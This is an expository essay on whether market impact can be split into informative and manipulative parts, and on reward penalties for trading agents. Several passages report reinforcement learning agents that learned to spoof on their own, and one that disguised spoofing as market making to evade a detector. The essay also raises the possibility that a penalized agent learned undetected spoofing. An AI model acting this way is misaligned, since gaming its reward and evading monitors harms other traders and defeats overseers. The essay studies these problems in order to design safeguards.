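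Tsaknaki and colleagues' simulated market is an extreme case, since nobody there has any information and every profitable round trip is manipulation. Charging c × G² after each of the 21 steps would remove the profit from the pattern their agent learned once c reached about 27, and no price discovery would be lost in that simulation. If the designer then gave the agent real information and kept the same penalty, the penalty would discourage informed trades as well.

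### Penalizing a pattern instead

Another approach is to penalize an agent for behaving like a known manipulator, regardless of how far it moves the price. Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, tried this with spoofing, in which a trader misleads others about supply or demand by placing orders it intends to cancel.

Byrd first wrote a program that spoofed a simulated market. It bought shares, then placed more buy orders just below the best bid. Other traders saw the apparent demand and bid the price up. The program then sold its shares and canceled the false orders. Byrd divided the simulated trading into about 2.6 million sequences of twenty order actions each, of which 3.2% came from the spoofer. He trained a neural network to score each sequence from 0 (honest) to 1 (spoofing). The network used only whether each action placed or canceled an order, and whether the order was to buy or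 sell. It wrongly flagged 36 honest sequences and missed one spoofing sequence in the data Byrd had held back for testing.

He then gave a reinforcement learning agent the ability to place and cancel orders and rewarded it for profit. It learned to spoof without any example to copy. In the penalized version, the agent's reward for closing a profitable position was

profit × (1 − score).

A $1,000 profit with a score of 0.75 would count as $250. Deducting the same percentage from every profit would not change which action is most profitable, so this penalty works only because the score depends on how the agent made the money.

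The table gives average daily results in dollars. The order-book traders are fast programs that predict prices from the orders on display, so false orders can mislead them.

| Agent | Average score | Agent's profit | Order-book traders | Fastest order-book trader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest hand-written rule | 0.000 | 517 | −1,654 | 1,985 |
| Learned, unable to cancel orders | 0.000 | 405 | −1,776 | 2,123 |
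| Spoofing hand-written rule | 0.842 | 48,627 | −158,853 | −14,827 |
| Learned, no penalty | 0.755 | 61,764 | −756,587 | −214,718 |
| Learned, penalized | 0.072 | 19,987 | −86,130 | −10,882 |

Byrd also tried making the agent less likely to choose actions that would look like spoofing, with similar results. He concludes that the penalized agent earns a good profit without learning to spoof. He states that in this work he equates spoofing with a high score from the network.

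The other columns give some reason for doubt. The penalized agent made about 39 times as much as the honest rule, and the order-book traders lost about 52 times as much. The fastest of them normally made money, but against the penalized agent it lost almost as much as it did against the hand-written spoofer. An average score of 0.072 could also mean that about one sequence in fourteen was still obvious spoofing. The agent may have found an honest way to profit from placing and canceling orders, as Byrd believes, or it may have learned a kind of spoofing that the network doesn't detect. Examining the low-scoring trades would help show which.

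This is still much better for price discovery than a gap penalty. An informed trader who buys shares and holds them doesn't look like a spoofer, so she keeps her whole reward even if she moves the price a lot. The designer also doesn't need to know the no-agent price or the asset's value.

But the network can detect only the kind of manipulation it was trained on. Both traders in the matched pair make a single purchase, so their scores would be identical. Mani places no false orders, and neither does the agent that Tsaknaki and colleagues trained. Byrd acknowledges this limit and suggests combining several detectors. False alarms may also be more common in real markets, where market makers constantly cancel orders for honest reasons.

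An agent may also learn to get around the detector. Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, describe an earlier experiment in which a program learned to disguise its spoofing as market making. When the researchers trained a detector against it, the program could eventually avoid detection only by making markets honestly. Kurshan and colleagues propose running such detectors beside each trading model and using others to check a whole firm's orders for spoofing that several agents carry out together. Regulators could run a third set across firms. The paper reports no new measurements of how well this design would work.

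*Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025) studies trading agents that use a language model to influence market sentiment. Byrd's network uses only order data, so it would miss this manipulation unless the agent's orders also resembled spoofing.

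## Can the no-agent price be estimated?

The calculations so far treated the no-agent price P0 as known. To estimate it, a designer must first decide what everyone else would do without the agent.

### Three markets without the agent

One way to define the no-agent price is to use a frozen market, where all the other traders' orders stay exactly as they were. In the reacting market, the others notice that the agent isn't trading and adjust their orders, but market makers still respond to orders as they did before. In the unsuspecting market, nobody ever expected such an agent, so market makers would have used a different pricing rule from the start.

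Kyle's one-round model shows how much the choice matters. As before, S = 1, s = 1, p0 = 100 and v = 101, and u is the noise traders' total order. The table gives the gap G that the informed trader leaves.

| Market without her | She alone knows v | One rival also knows v |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Reacting | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Unsuspecting | 0.50 + 0.50u | 0.17 − 0.03u |

If only she knows v, nobody else has a reason to change their orders in her absence, so the gap is the same in the frozen and reacting markets. A rival who also knew v would buy more in her absence, which would halve the gap in the reacting market.

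In the unsuspecting market, market makers face no informed trader if she alone could know v, so λ is zero and the price stays at 100 whatever the noise traders do. The gap then includes the noise traders' impact as well as hers. If they sell 2 on net, G is −0.50 even though she bought. With c = 2, her average deduction is 1.00, compared with 0.50 in the frozen market. If v had been 100, she would have placed no order, but her average deduction would still have been 0.50.

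A contract holder has the opposite effect on the pricing rule. When market makers know that contract holders trade alongside the informed trader, λ falls from 0.50 to 0.35. Someone with 2 contracts therefore leaves a gap of 0.35 in the frozen and reacting markets, and 0.35 − 0.15u in the unsuspecting one. In principle, this effect could distinguish the two, because the informed trader makes prices more sensitive to noise and the contract holder makes them less sensitive. But a hedger would look just like the contract holder. The difference also comes from what market makers expect of a whole class of traders, and one agent among thousands would probably change λ too little for anyone to measure.

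Bonart (2026), in *Diffusive in plain sight*, uses something close to the unsuspecting market. He counts both the direct effect of a strategy's orders and the adjustments other traders make once those orders leave a predictable pattern in prices as the strategy's impact, because neither would exist without it. He assumes price changes would be unpredictable with or without the strategy, since arbitrageurs would trade away any pattern. *Diffusive Market Impact* (2026) builds a model on the same assumption.

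The assumption lets us estimate the gap roughly without knowing P0. Bonart derives the familiar rule that impact grows with the square root of the volume traded for trading that carries no information. He estimates that a strategy accounting for 1–2% of a typical stock's volume could, over a quarter, push the price between 0.5% and 2% away from where it would have been. His argument covers strategies that run steadily for a long time, not single orders.

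Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth (2026), in *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law*, object that Bonart's argument determines how widely impact varies but not its average in the direction of the trade. They also doubt that traders in an anonymous market could identify one trader's orders and adapt to her. If they are right, removing a single agent would barely change how others trade, so the reacting market would be a good substitute for the unsuspecting one. This would not hold if every trading program were removed at once.

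Bouchaud and colleagues also stress that the no-agent price, P0, reflects only the rest of the market's trading and is not an efficient or fundamental price. If other manipulators are active, P0 may be far from V.

### Replaying the exchange's records

An exchange matches orders by fixed rules, so the same orders in the same sequence always produce the same prices. Farmer and Zamani (2006), in *Mechanical vs. informational components of price impact*, used this to build frozen markets from the London Stock Exchange's electronic order records for AstraZeneca, Vodafone and Lloyds from 2000 to 2002. The records contain about 10.6 million events and 2.2 million trades in total.

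Researchers deleted one market order, left every later order and cancellation in place, and reran the matching rules. They called the difference between the real and replayed prices the order's mechanical impact. They subtracted this from the total price change after the order and called the remainder its informational impact.

Immediately after an AstraZeneca order, mechanical impact averaged about 17% of the usual bid-ask spread. It then decayed toward zero, later shrinking by roughly two thirds each time the number of trades doubled. The total price change grew to just over 30% of the spread within 100 events and seemed to level off there. The informational remainder therefore grew from zero to almost the whole change. The other two stocks behaved similarly, although Farmer and Zamani fitted the decay rate over a fairly short range and gave no error bars.

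Mechanical impact must eventually reach zero, because the real and replayed markets differ only in the orders that were waiting in the book at the time of the deletion. As those orders trade or expire, the two books become the same. This decay is therefore not evidence that the full effect of a trade fades.

The replay also becomes less believable as it goes on. Suppose that deleting a purchase leaves an offer to sell in the book, and it now trades with a bid that another trader later canceled in the real market. In the replay, that trader holds shares he never actually bought, yet he places the same orders as before. For AstraZeneca, about 35% of deletions left at least one later cancellation with nothing to cancel.

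The remainder labeled "informational" includes several things besides information reaching the price. Mani raised the price because market makers revised their quotes after seeing him buy. A replay without his purchases would keep those revised quotes, so nearly all of the rise would count as informational, and a penalty based on this P0 would hardly affect him.

The remainder also includes price changes that the order didn't cause. Suppose ten investors read the same good news and buy separately. The price rise from the last nine purchases would count toward the informational impact of the first, although those purchases would have happened anyway. The same happens when one trader splits a large order into pieces and the replay deletes only one of them. A designer could avoid the splitting problem by deleting all of the agent's orders, but she couldn't delete other people's responses to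 the news without knowing which orders those were. Farmer and Zamani acknowledge that they can't tell from their data whether an order caused the later ones or merely shared a cause with them, and they suspect that both happen.

The remainder can be odd. They found that about 13% of AstraZeneca market orders had no mechanical impact at any point, yet after purchases of this kind, the price fell by an average of 0.4 spreads over the next 20 trades. The buying is unlikely to have caused the fall. Farmer and Zamani suggest that these are often small purchases made just before the price drops. New offers to sell then appear below the old ask, so the price ends up the same with or without the purchase. A fall that was coming anyway therefore counts as the purchase's informational impact.

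### Running a simulated market twice

In a simulation, other traders can react. Thumm and Chen (2026), in *Market Impact Estimation via Causal Foundation Models*, used ABIDES, a simulator in which many trading programs send orders to an exchange. They added a program that carried out a large order over 15 minutes, at about 25–40% of trading volume. They then reran the market with the same random seed, replacing that program with one that placed no orders. This replacement kept the other programs' random numbers and message delays the same, so the two runs were identical until the large order began.

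Over 1,000 pairs of runs, the large order moved the price in its own direction by an average of 0.28 standard deviations of the price before the order began (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.50). But the effect varied widely, with a standard deviation across pairs of 3.6 in the same units, almost thirteen times the average. Some of this variation arose because Thumm and Chen compared the prices at different times in different pairs. Much of the rest probably comes from chain reactions, in which one extra trade changes what another program does, which changes what a third does. If the differences are roughly normal, the order moved the price in the opposite direction in about 47% of pairs.

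A squared penalty would therefore punish nearly nothing but accidents that the agent couldn't foresee. The average of G² is about 0.28² + 3.6², or 13.0, and the order's average push of 0.28 contributes less than 1% of that. If small orders set off similar chains of reactions, the penalty would act much like a fixed charge for trading at all.

The designer could instead average G over many pairs of runs and square the result. With this much variation, she would need about 5,000 pairs to reduce the standard error to 0.05. The penalty would then apply to the agent's strategy as a whole, not to the outcome of a particular run.

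Another way to pair two runs is to leave the agent in and turn off the market's response to it. Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *TradeGauntlet*, do this in a simulator built to test controls on trading agents. The agent's orders can change the balance between buy and sell orders in the book, and when the response is on, other traders' quotes move toward the heavier side. The measure is

D = final wealth with the response on − final wealth with it off,

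with the same random events and the same trading controls in both runs. A positive D means that the strategy gained from the price response. This resembles the earlier idea of comparing a trader's profit with what the same trades would have earned at the no-agent price, except that here the trades themselves can also change.

Nandi and colleagues warn that D does not measure manipulation. In their tests with a price response fitted to Microsoft data, a patient market maker they wrote as an example of legitimate trading had a D of 10.7. The best deceptive schedule from their main searches, which displayed orders, traded on the other side and then canceled, had a D of about 5.0. A designer who penalized D would therefore punish the market maker more heavily. The deceptive schedules also lost money overall, because the price response offset only part of what they lost by paying the spread.

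D also depends heavily on the response the designer assumes. In one version, quotes jump when the imbalance between buy and sell orders passes a threshold. The schedule the search found gained nothing from this response with a threshold of 0.4, but gained 48 with a threshold of 0.2. Nandi and colleagues chose these thresholds rather than estimating them from market data. A simulator gives the exact no-agent result for its own market, but that result is only as useful as the simulated traders are realistic.

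### When information moves both orders and prices

Nobody can rerun a real market without the agent, so the usual substitute is to estimate from past data how much prices change when people buy or sell, then subtract the estimated effect of the agent's own orders. But some people buy because they foresee a rise. A simple regression would attribute a rise to the early reader of the crop report, even though it would have happened without her.

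The error can be large. In Kyle's one-round example, the informed trader's impact is 0.50, but the average price change over a period that includes the announcement is 1.00.

A simple version of Thumm and Chen's model has a hidden flow of information U, which affects both the order flow A and the price:

A = wU + other orders

price change = λA + γU + noise

Here λ is the true effect of orders. The number w is how strongly information drives orders, and γ is how strongly it moves the price by other routes, such as news reports. A regression of price changes on orders doesn't find λ. It finds

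λ + γ × Cov(A, U)/Var(A).

For example, let λ and γ both be 0.5 and w be 1. If the information and the other orders each have a variance of 1, then Cov(A, U) is 1 and Var(A) is 2. The regression gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 1/2 = 0.75, which overstates the effect of orders by 50%.

Thumm and Chen work in continuous time, where information, orders and the price each drift back toward their averages at speeds θU, θA and θY. The bias from hidden information becomes

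γ × [Cov(A, U) + w × Var(U)/(θY + θU)] / [(θY + θA) × Var(A)].

As in the simple version, the bias is proportional to γ and disappears if information doesn't affect orders. In Kyle's one-round market, the bias would be zero until the announcement, because information reaches the price only through orders.

Thumm and Chen checked the formula in simulations where hidden information accounted for 70% of the variation in order flow. The regression's estimate rose with γ at a rate within 2% of the formula's prediction. At the highest γ tested, the regression overestimated the effect of orders by about 68%. With γ at zero, it underestimated the effect by about 43%, because prices in this model respond gradually, so short bursts of buying move them less than steady buying does. At some γ in between, the two errors cancel and the estimate is correct only by coincidence.

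They then trained a neural network on simulated markets with many different values of λ and γ. For each training example, they knew how the price would have moved with and without an imposed change in order flow. The network learned to estimate a trade's effect from the market's earlier history, and it was much more accurate than the regressions in simulations with strong hidden information.

ABIDES was a harder test, since the network had never trained on it. The network predicted an average impact of 0.38, compared with the 0.28 that Thumm and Chen measured with the silent twin. The prediction falls within the measurement's confidence interval, but that interval is wide enough to include many other values. The square-root rule, which needed no training, gave 0.42. For single runs, the network's predictions correlated at only 0.11 with the measured impact. Thumm and Chen calculate that random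 variation in each run would keep any method's correlation below about 0.2. So the network may be able to estimate an average gap, but it can't recover P0 on a given day.

More data wouldn't solve the problem. In the simple version, a market with λ = 0.5 and γ = 0.5 can produce exactly the same pattern of orders and prices as one with λ = 0.75 and γ = 0, if the second has slightly more noise. Buying one share raises the price by 50 cents in the first market and 75 cents in the second, but nobody who sees only the orders and prices could tell which market they were in.

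Statisticians call such an effect "not identified." Thumm and Chen say the effect in their own problem is not identified unless the researcher has either an instrument or a prior. An instrument is something that changes how much the agent trades but is otherwise unconnected to the price. A prior is a set of assumptions about what markets are like, which their network gets from the simulated markets it is trained on.

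The network's impact estimates depend heavily on the choice of training markets. When the training markets also included sudden jumps in hidden information, its estimates of impact outside those markets fell to between a third and an eighth of their former size, because large price moves now had another possible explanation. The network trained with jumps fitted its own training markets well, so a good fit there didn't show which network was right.

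Thumm and Chen also applied the original network to real trading in Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies. They picked quiet moments, gave the network inputs indicating that a large burst of trading had just happened, and found that it predicted a price move of about 1.35 standard deviations where there had been no systematic move. They describe their real-market results as consistent with price impact, but not as proof that the network had detected it.

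### Trading at random

A designer can create an instrument by randomizing some of the agent's trades. If a coin flip decides whether the agent buys or sells, its orders are unrelated to news, its own forecasts or what other investors are doing. On average, the difference between prices after random purchases and after random sales is therefore the effect of the orders.

Some firms already make random trades to measure their trading costs. A Risk.net profile, *Buy-side quants of the year*, reports that Capital Fund Management ran one such test for a year. The profile's subjects, Kevin Webster and Nicholas Westray, work on making these experiments cheaper. Random trades cost money, and a firm needs many of them. If a random order for 1% of a day's volume moves the price by a tenth of a typical day's swing, and the firm measures the effect over a whole day, it needs about 400 such orders to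 distinguish the effect from zero. Estimating it to within about 10% takes around 10,000. Measuring over a shorter period would reduce the noise but miss slower reactions.

*Getting More for Less* (Webster and Westray, 2025) combines a small set of random trades with a much larger set of ordinary ones. Webster and Westray fit an impact model to the ordinary trades using regularization, which shrinks the model's estimates toward zero, and use the random trades to decide how much shrinkage to apply. The ordinary trades keep the estimate stable, and the random ones correct its bias. In their simulation, this method gave better results with 250 random trades than a standard experiment did with 1,250. Another Risk.net article, *Exploiting causal biases in market impact models*, reported that nobody had yet tested the method in live trading.

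Random trading also lets researchers test for an effect without a model of the market. *Time series experiments and causal estimands* (2017) develops exact tests that rely only on the randomization and applies them to the costs of trading. If the agent's orders had no effect, prices would have been the same whatever the random draws had been. Researchers can therefore repeat the draws many times on a computer and see how often chance alone produces a difference as large as the observed one.

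Different experiments measure different gaps. In the two-trader example, a random extra order the same size as the informed trader's would raise the price by 0.33, because her rival wouldn't know to trade differently. The designer could instead wait until the agent wants to trade, then flip a coin to decide whether to let it. The agent's information is the same on average whether the trade is allowed or blocked, so it doesn't bias the comparison. If the designer blocks a purchase, the rival may notice that the price is still too low and buy more, so the experiment would measure a gap closer to 0.17. For a gap penalty, blocking the agent's own orders seems like the better experiment, although the agent loses the profit on every trade it misses.

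Neither experiment measures prices in the unsuspecting market, because other traders have already adapted to the agent and know nothing about the coin. Both also measure averages, so the designer can use the average effect of buying a share to calculate an expected gap for today's order, but not exactly what today's price would have been.

### If P0 were exact

Suppose she did know the no-agent price, as Thumm and Chen did in each pair of ABIDES runs. Their large order came from a program that traded by the clock and had no information. The other programs respond to orders and prices, not to the reasons behind them. If the program that placed the large order had known the asset's true value and placed the same orders at the same moments, the prices in both runs and the gap between them would have been exactly the same. The same would be true if it had held a contract outside the market that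 paid more when the price moved.

If the designer knew P0 exactly, she could therefore measure how far the agent moved the price and charge a gap penalty without any error in G. But she still couldn't tell from the two price paths whether the impact was informative, manipulative or liquidity-driven, and the penalty would treat an informed trader and a manipulator alike if they had the same expected gains. To tell them apart, she would need other evidence, such as what the agent knew, what else it held, or what the asset turned out to be worth.

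## Can order and price records show which impact carried information?

Exchanges record every order and every price, and market makers search these records for signs of informed trading because they lose money whenever they mistake an informed trader for someone else. The designer of a trading agent might start with the same records when looking for a pattern that separates informed trades from manipulative ones.

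### Market makers can use the pattern too

In the earlier example, a share was worth either 99 or 101, 20% of arriving investors knew which, and the ask was 100.27. About 27% of buyers were informed. A purchase by an informed buyer means the share is worth 101, while any other purchase leaves the best estimate at 100. The impact of a purchase in dollars therefore equals the chance that the buyer is informed.

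Suppose somebody finds a pattern in the public record that divides purchases into two groups, one with 60% informed buyers and the other with 10%. Once market makers know the pattern, they raise their estimate to 100.60 after a purchase in the first group and to 100.10 after one in the second, so the two groups no longer have the same impact. If two orders have the same impact, then, market makers must think them equally likely to be informed, and a designer who looks at the same record at the same moment can't distinguish them any better.

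The matched pair is the extreme case, since its two orders leave identical records until v becomes public. Real markets seem to be similar. *Co-impact* (2018), a study of large orders by US institutions, found that prices respond mainly to the net flow of those orders rather than to each order separately.

The argument assumes that market makers are fast, compete with one another, and see everything the designer sees. If they take a minute to detect what a better program detects in a second, the program can tell informative orders from manipulative ones in the meantime. It could also profit by trading during that delay, which gives everyone else a reason to catch up.

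Market makers on an anonymous exchange also don't know who sent each order, but the exchange usually does, and a designer knows which orders came from her own agent. If the records identify accounts, she might notice that one account always buys just before a benchmark is set and never at other times, though even then she could learn nothing from a single purchase.

The designer's biggest advantage over a market maker is that she can look at what the price did later, while the market maker has to quote a price now. In Kyle's one-round market, the value is on average 0.80 from the starting price in the direction the informed trader traded. For the contract holder, the average is zero, with a standard deviation of 1. About half a dozen announcements would be enough to tell the two traders apart.

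### Treating the lasting part as information

Joel Hasbrouck turned this idea into a standard method in *Measuring the Information Content of Stock Trades* (1991). If a purchase raises the price only because a market maker has run low on shares, the price should fall back once he restocks, but if the purchase conveyed information, the increase should last. Hasbrouck therefore measured a trade's information content by its lasting effect on the price.

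His method fits two equations to the record. One predicts the next change in the quotes from recent quote changes and trades. The other uses the same history to predict whether the next trade will be a purchase or a sale. The researcher then feeds in a purchase that the second equation didn't predict, runs both equations forward, and adds up the predicted quote changes. If the predicted quotes rise 3 cents at once and later fall 1 cent, the estimated information content is 2 cents.

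The purchase has to be a surprise because market makers have already allowed for the trades they expect. In a simple model that Bouchaud describes, if the next trade after a run of buying has a 75% chance of being another purchase, that purchase would move the price half as far as it would with even odds. A sale would move it one and a half times as far.

The result is an average over all the surprise trades in a stock, so it can't identify which of them were informed. When the informed trader and the contract holder both trade in Kyle's one-round market, λ is 0.35, and a regression would assign 35 cents of information to every share anyone buys. Once v is public, each share the informed trader bought is associated with an average rise of 71 cents, and each share the contract holder bought with no rise.

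The method also counts any lasting impact as information, including all the permanent impact in Tsaknaki and colleagues' simulated market, where no trader has any information.

### Trades with a known motive

A better test starts with trades whose motives were recorded. Gomes and Waelbroeck (2015), in *Is market impact a measure of the information value of trades?*, examined institutional trades, about a quarter of which were labeled as cash-flow trades. The institution had made these to handle money coming in or going out, so they presumably contained no information about value. Gomes and Waelbroeck grouped the trades into metaorders, large orders that a trader executes as many small ones.

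The cash-flow metaorders and the others had similar impact during trading, as expected from the argument about market makers. Afterwards, the impact of the cash-flow metaorders disappeared almost completely within two to five days on average, while the others lost only about a third of their peak impact.

The remaining two thirds matches a theory of fair pricing. If impact grows with the square root of the amount bought so far, a buyer's average price is two thirds of the way from the starting price to the peak. If the price then settles at that level, the buyer has paid what the shares are now worth, so neither side has an immediate profit.

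This is good evidence that reversal can separate informed trades from uninformed ones on average. But the trades that reversed were lawful, so a designer can't use reversal alone to stop manipulation without also penalizing lawful uninformed traders such as pension funds.

Brokmann, Sérié and colleagues (2014), in *Slow decay of impact in equity markets*, also doubt that the plateau at two thirds shows lasting impact. A fund that buys today will probably buy more tomorrow, and tomorrow's purchases hold the price up while today's impact fades. They add that "informed" means little without a time horizon. If a fund expects its purchase to pay off over several months, a price measured after a few days can't show whether the fund was right.

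They illustrate the problem with an imaginary market in which impact vanishes as soon as each trade ends. An investor there trades on a forecast that comes true gradually. Someone who averaged the price after her trades would find an apparent impact that came entirely from the forecast. It would start at zero and, in one of their examples, level off at 1.5 times the true initial impact.

### Removing the forecast

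Brokmann and colleagues could correct for this because they worked at Capital Fund Management and had its daily price forecasts as well as its trades. The forecasts typically had a horizon of 10 to 100 days. Their data covered 1.6 million metaorders in European, US, Japanese and Australian shares from 2011 to 2013, most of them between 0.1% and 5% of trading volume.

They modeled the price after a metaorder as the sum of two parts:

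price change = initial impact × I(t) + forecast × H(t)

After t days, I(t) is the share of the impact that remains, and H(t) is the share of the forecast that has come true. I(t) was estimated in a single regression of each day's price change on the firm's recent orders and forecasts.

Without any correction, the price stayed near the firm's average purchase price for several days, as the fair-pricing theory predicts. With the effect of the firm's other orders removed, the price fell well below that level. With the effect of the forecasts removed as well, the impact was close to zero after about ten days. Most of the correction came from the other orders, because little of a 10-to-100-day forecast comes true in the first few days.

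The impact of these trades faded even though the firm had reasons to make them. Subtracting the price rise that the firm foresaw leaves an estimate of the gap. The informed trader's gap also closes in Kyle's model, so the fading doesn't show that the firm's trades were uninformed.

A persistence test therefore has to use the whole price change, including the part the trader predicted, so it mainly measures whether her forecast was right. The trader who reads a crop report a minute early would pass easily, even if her purchase had no effect on the price.

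Brokmann and colleagues discuss a weakness in the regression. It adds up the impact of successive orders, but the square-root rule implies that five equal orders together move the price only about 2.2 times as far as one. If that rule held over five days, the regression would show impact decaying by about 60% even if the impact were permanent. They repeated the analysis with two-day periods and got essentially the same results, so they think most of the decay is real. They also found that impact faded faster when the firm had been trading more heavily, which their model doesn't allow for.

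### Waiting fifty days

Bucci, Benzaquen and colleagues (2019) used the same title for a study of many investors over a longer period. Their data covered about 8 million metaorders in US shares from January 2007 to June 2010, but did not include the reasons for the trades.

By the close of the same day, impact had fallen on average to 66% of its peak. This matches the two-thirds plateau, but impact kept falling. About four fifths of that closing level remained at the next day's close. Bucci and colleagues followed the decay for 50 days, after correcting for orders' tendency to repeat over several days. One fit gave a final level of about 42% of the first day's closing impact, and another gave zero, plus or minus 0.19.

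Their preferred reading is that roughly a third of the peak impact remains. Suppose that an informed investor buys until the price reaches her forecast, so that none of her impact fades. Then

lasting impact = f × peak impact + (1 − f) × what uninformed orders leave behind

where f is the fraction of orders that were informed. If uninformed orders leave nothing behind, f is one third. If they leave a fifth of their peak impact, f is only one sixth, and if they leave a third, nobody was informed. The plateau is the same in all three cases.

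Finding f requires knowing the lasting impact of uninformed orders. Bucci and colleagues write that measuring this precisely, for orders of different sizes, "seems to be out of reach". The measurement would need a large set of orders that everyone agrees contained no information, and even then the long-run estimate would be very noisy.

### Shuffling the traders

Other researchers doubt that impact has much to do with information. In *The "double" square-root law*, Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues (2025) studied trading in 100 heavily traded stocks and funds on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2018. Their data had a code for the trader behind each order, so they could group the orders into real metaorders, which followed the square-root rule.

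Maitrier and colleagues then shuffled the codes at random among the market orders, without changing the orders or prices. A run of purchases with the same code now came from unrelated traders. These artificial metaorders followed the same square-root rule as the real ones. They conclude that impact is essentially mechanical.

The shuffle is strong evidence against theories in which market makers detect a particular trader's metaorder and respond to it. It is weaker evidence against information-based explanations in general, because the artificial metaorders are made of real orders, some of which may have come from informed traders. If market makers can't tell orders apart and respond a little to each, as in Kyle's model, swapping the names afterwards wouldn't change the measured impact. Maitrier and colleagues also mention an unpublished 2010 experiment in which a firm sent random orders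 and found similar impact, but Kyle's model predicts that result too.

A market with no informed traders would separate the two explanations, because Kyle's λ would be zero but mechanical impact would remain. Shuffling codes in the records cannot create such a market.

Muhle-Karbe, Ouazzani Chahdi and colleagues (2026), in *A unified theory of order flow, market impact, and volatility*, divide orders in another way. Core orders come from people with their own reasons to trade, and reaction orders are responses to other orders, such as those of high-frequency market makers. The price in their model depends on how much net buying the market expects in the future:

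price = starting price + κ × expected total net purchases

Here κ is the permanent price change per share. The asset's value V doesn't appear in the equation. A purchase raises the price because it makes further purchases more likely.

H0 measures the persistence of core orders and would be 0.5 if purchases and sales followed each other like coin flips. Its estimated value is 0.75 to 0.80 in data on 40 stocks from 2021 to 2024. In the model, impact grows as order size raised to the power 2 − 2H0, so an H0 of 0.75 gives a power of 0.5, which is the square-root rule.

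Splitting orders into core and reaction orders doesn't identify the informed ones, because core orders include those of an informed investor, a pension fund and Mani. The model also assumes that the market responds to core and reaction orders in the same way, because market participants can't tell them apart. The estimate of H0 describes the flow of orders as a whole and doesn't classify individual orders.

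### Where a persistence test goes wrong

A test can mistake manipulation for information if it ends before anything has corrected the price. If no news came out for a month after Mani's last sale, a test that ended after a week would count the 50 cents of impact he left in the quotes as informative.

Bouchaud's Risk.net column *Markets never forget* explains why the correction may be slow. Investors have only a vague idea of what an asset is worth, so they treat its price as evidence of what others know. When uninformed buying raises the price, they raise their estimates too. Bouchaud cites an estimate by Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen that buying $1 of US shares without special information raises the total value of the market by about $5 over several months.

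This could be consistent with the finding that impact fades to almost nothing in ten days. In Bouchaud's theory, lasting impact is proportional to the amount bought and also depends on daily volatility and daily trading volume. Roughly, a buy order for 1% of a day's volume would first raise the price by about 10% of a typical day's swing. Nine tenths of that rise would fade, leaving the price higher by about 1% of the swing. That is too small to see in most studies, but a fund that bought this much every day for 100 days would raise the price by about a full day's swing.

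The opposite error is to miss information because other news hides it. Suppose an informed buy order for 1% of a day's volume has an impact that lasts in full. Over the next ten days, the price will also move by about three typical daily swings for unrelated reasons. The chance that the price ends above where it started is then about 51%, compared with 50% if the order had no information and its impact disappeared.

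Under the same assumptions, averaging over about 4,000 independent orders would be enough to distinguish impact that lasts ten days from impact that disappears, and about 20,000 would be enough at 50 days. A large firm can collect that many, as Capital Fund Management did. But the average describes the agent's trades as a group, so an agent that manipulated in a tenth of its trades and used real information in the rest could still show lasting impact on average.

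### Investors known to be informed

Researchers have also tried to detect informed trading from spreads and price impact, without waiting to see what the price does later. In theory, both rise when informed traders are active.

Collin-Dufresne and Fos (2015), in *Do Prices Reveal the Presence of Informed Trading?*, tested this with activist investors, who buy a large stake in a company and then press it to change. In the United States, an investor who acquires more than 5% of a company's shares must file a Schedule 13D form, which lists her trades over the previous 60 days. These investors have valuable information because they know they are about to announce a large stake. The shares beat the market by around 10% over about two months around the filing, according to figures that Collin-Dufresne and Fos presented in 2012 with *Insider trading, stochastic liquidity, and equilibrium prices*.

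The same figures compare the days when the activists traded with the days when they didn't:

| | Activist traded | Activist didn't trade |
|---|---|---|
| Daily return above the market's | 0.62% | −0.04% |
| Share of the company's stock traded that day | 2.18% | 0.85% |
| Estimated λ (in millionths) | 12.4 | 16.8 |
| Bid-ask spread | 1.09% | 1.26% |

On the days the activists traded, they accounted for about a quarter of trading volume, and prices rose. Yet λ was 27% lower and the spread was narrower on those days, so anyone using these measures to find informed trading would have picked the wrong days.

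One reason is that the activists chose when to buy. In Kyle's one-round model, more noise trading lowers λ, and a 36% rise in s would be enough to explain the difference. Collin-Dufresne and Fos extend Kyle's model to let the amount of noise trading vary over time, and in their version the informed trader trades more when there is more noise trading to hide her orders.

The other reason is that the activists often used limit orders. When somebody sells to a waiting limit buy order, standard methods for classifying trades count the trade as a sale because the seller started it. They can therefore count an activist's informed purchase as a sale.

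A benchmark manipulator, by contrast, would prefer a large λ because she profits from moving the price. In the matched pair, each trader expects to make 0.50 when λ is 0.5. If λ were 0.25, the informed trader would expect to make 1.00 and the contract holder only 0.25. A large λ when a trade occurs could therefore indicate manipulation rather than information.

Market liquidity at the time of a trade is only a limited clue to whether the trader is informed or manipulating the price. Hedgers also prefer liquid markets, so trading at a liquid moment doesn't show that somebody is informed. A manipulator usually can't choose when the benchmark is set, and an honest trader whose contracts expire at that time has to trade then too. If purchases in illiquid markets did come mostly from manipulators, market makers would learn to raise their prices less in response to those purchases.

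### Counting purchases and sales

The best-known attempt to measure informed trading from orders alone is PIN, the probability of informed trading, which David Easley and colleagues introduced in 1996. It assumes that uninformed investors buy and sell at steady rates, and that informed traders add either purchases or sales on days with private news. Suppose uninformed investors make 60 purchases and 60 sales a day, and informed traders add 60 trades on the 40% of days with news. Informed traders then make 24 of the 144 trades on an average day, so PIN is about 17%. Researchers estimate these rates from how often purchases and sales are out of balance.

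Back, Crotty and Li (2017), in *Identifying Information Asymmetry in Securities Markets*, list several studies in which PIN gave implausible results. Before merger announcements, when some people probably know about the deal, PIN fell, while spreads and Hasbrouck's measure of lasting impact rose. PIN was higher for US Treasury bills than for individual stocks, although few people have private information about Treasury bills, and higher after earnings announcements than before them. One of the studies concluded that the PIN model misclassifies heavy trading as private information. In Collin-Dufresne and Fos's data, PIN averaged 0.43 in the 60 days before a Schedule 13D filing and 0.50 in a similar period a year earlier.

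Back and colleagues explain why counting orders may not measure private information, even in principle. If investors expect a stock to have a lot of private information, market makers respond more strongly to orders, which makes the informed trader more cautious. In their model, the two effects cancel exactly, so the pattern of orders is the same however much private information there is.

Kyle's one-round model has the same property. If S rises from 1 to 4, the typical mispricing and the price response λ both double, so the informed trader trades the same amount as before. Because the orders look the same in both markets, a researcher needs both orders and prices to estimate S.

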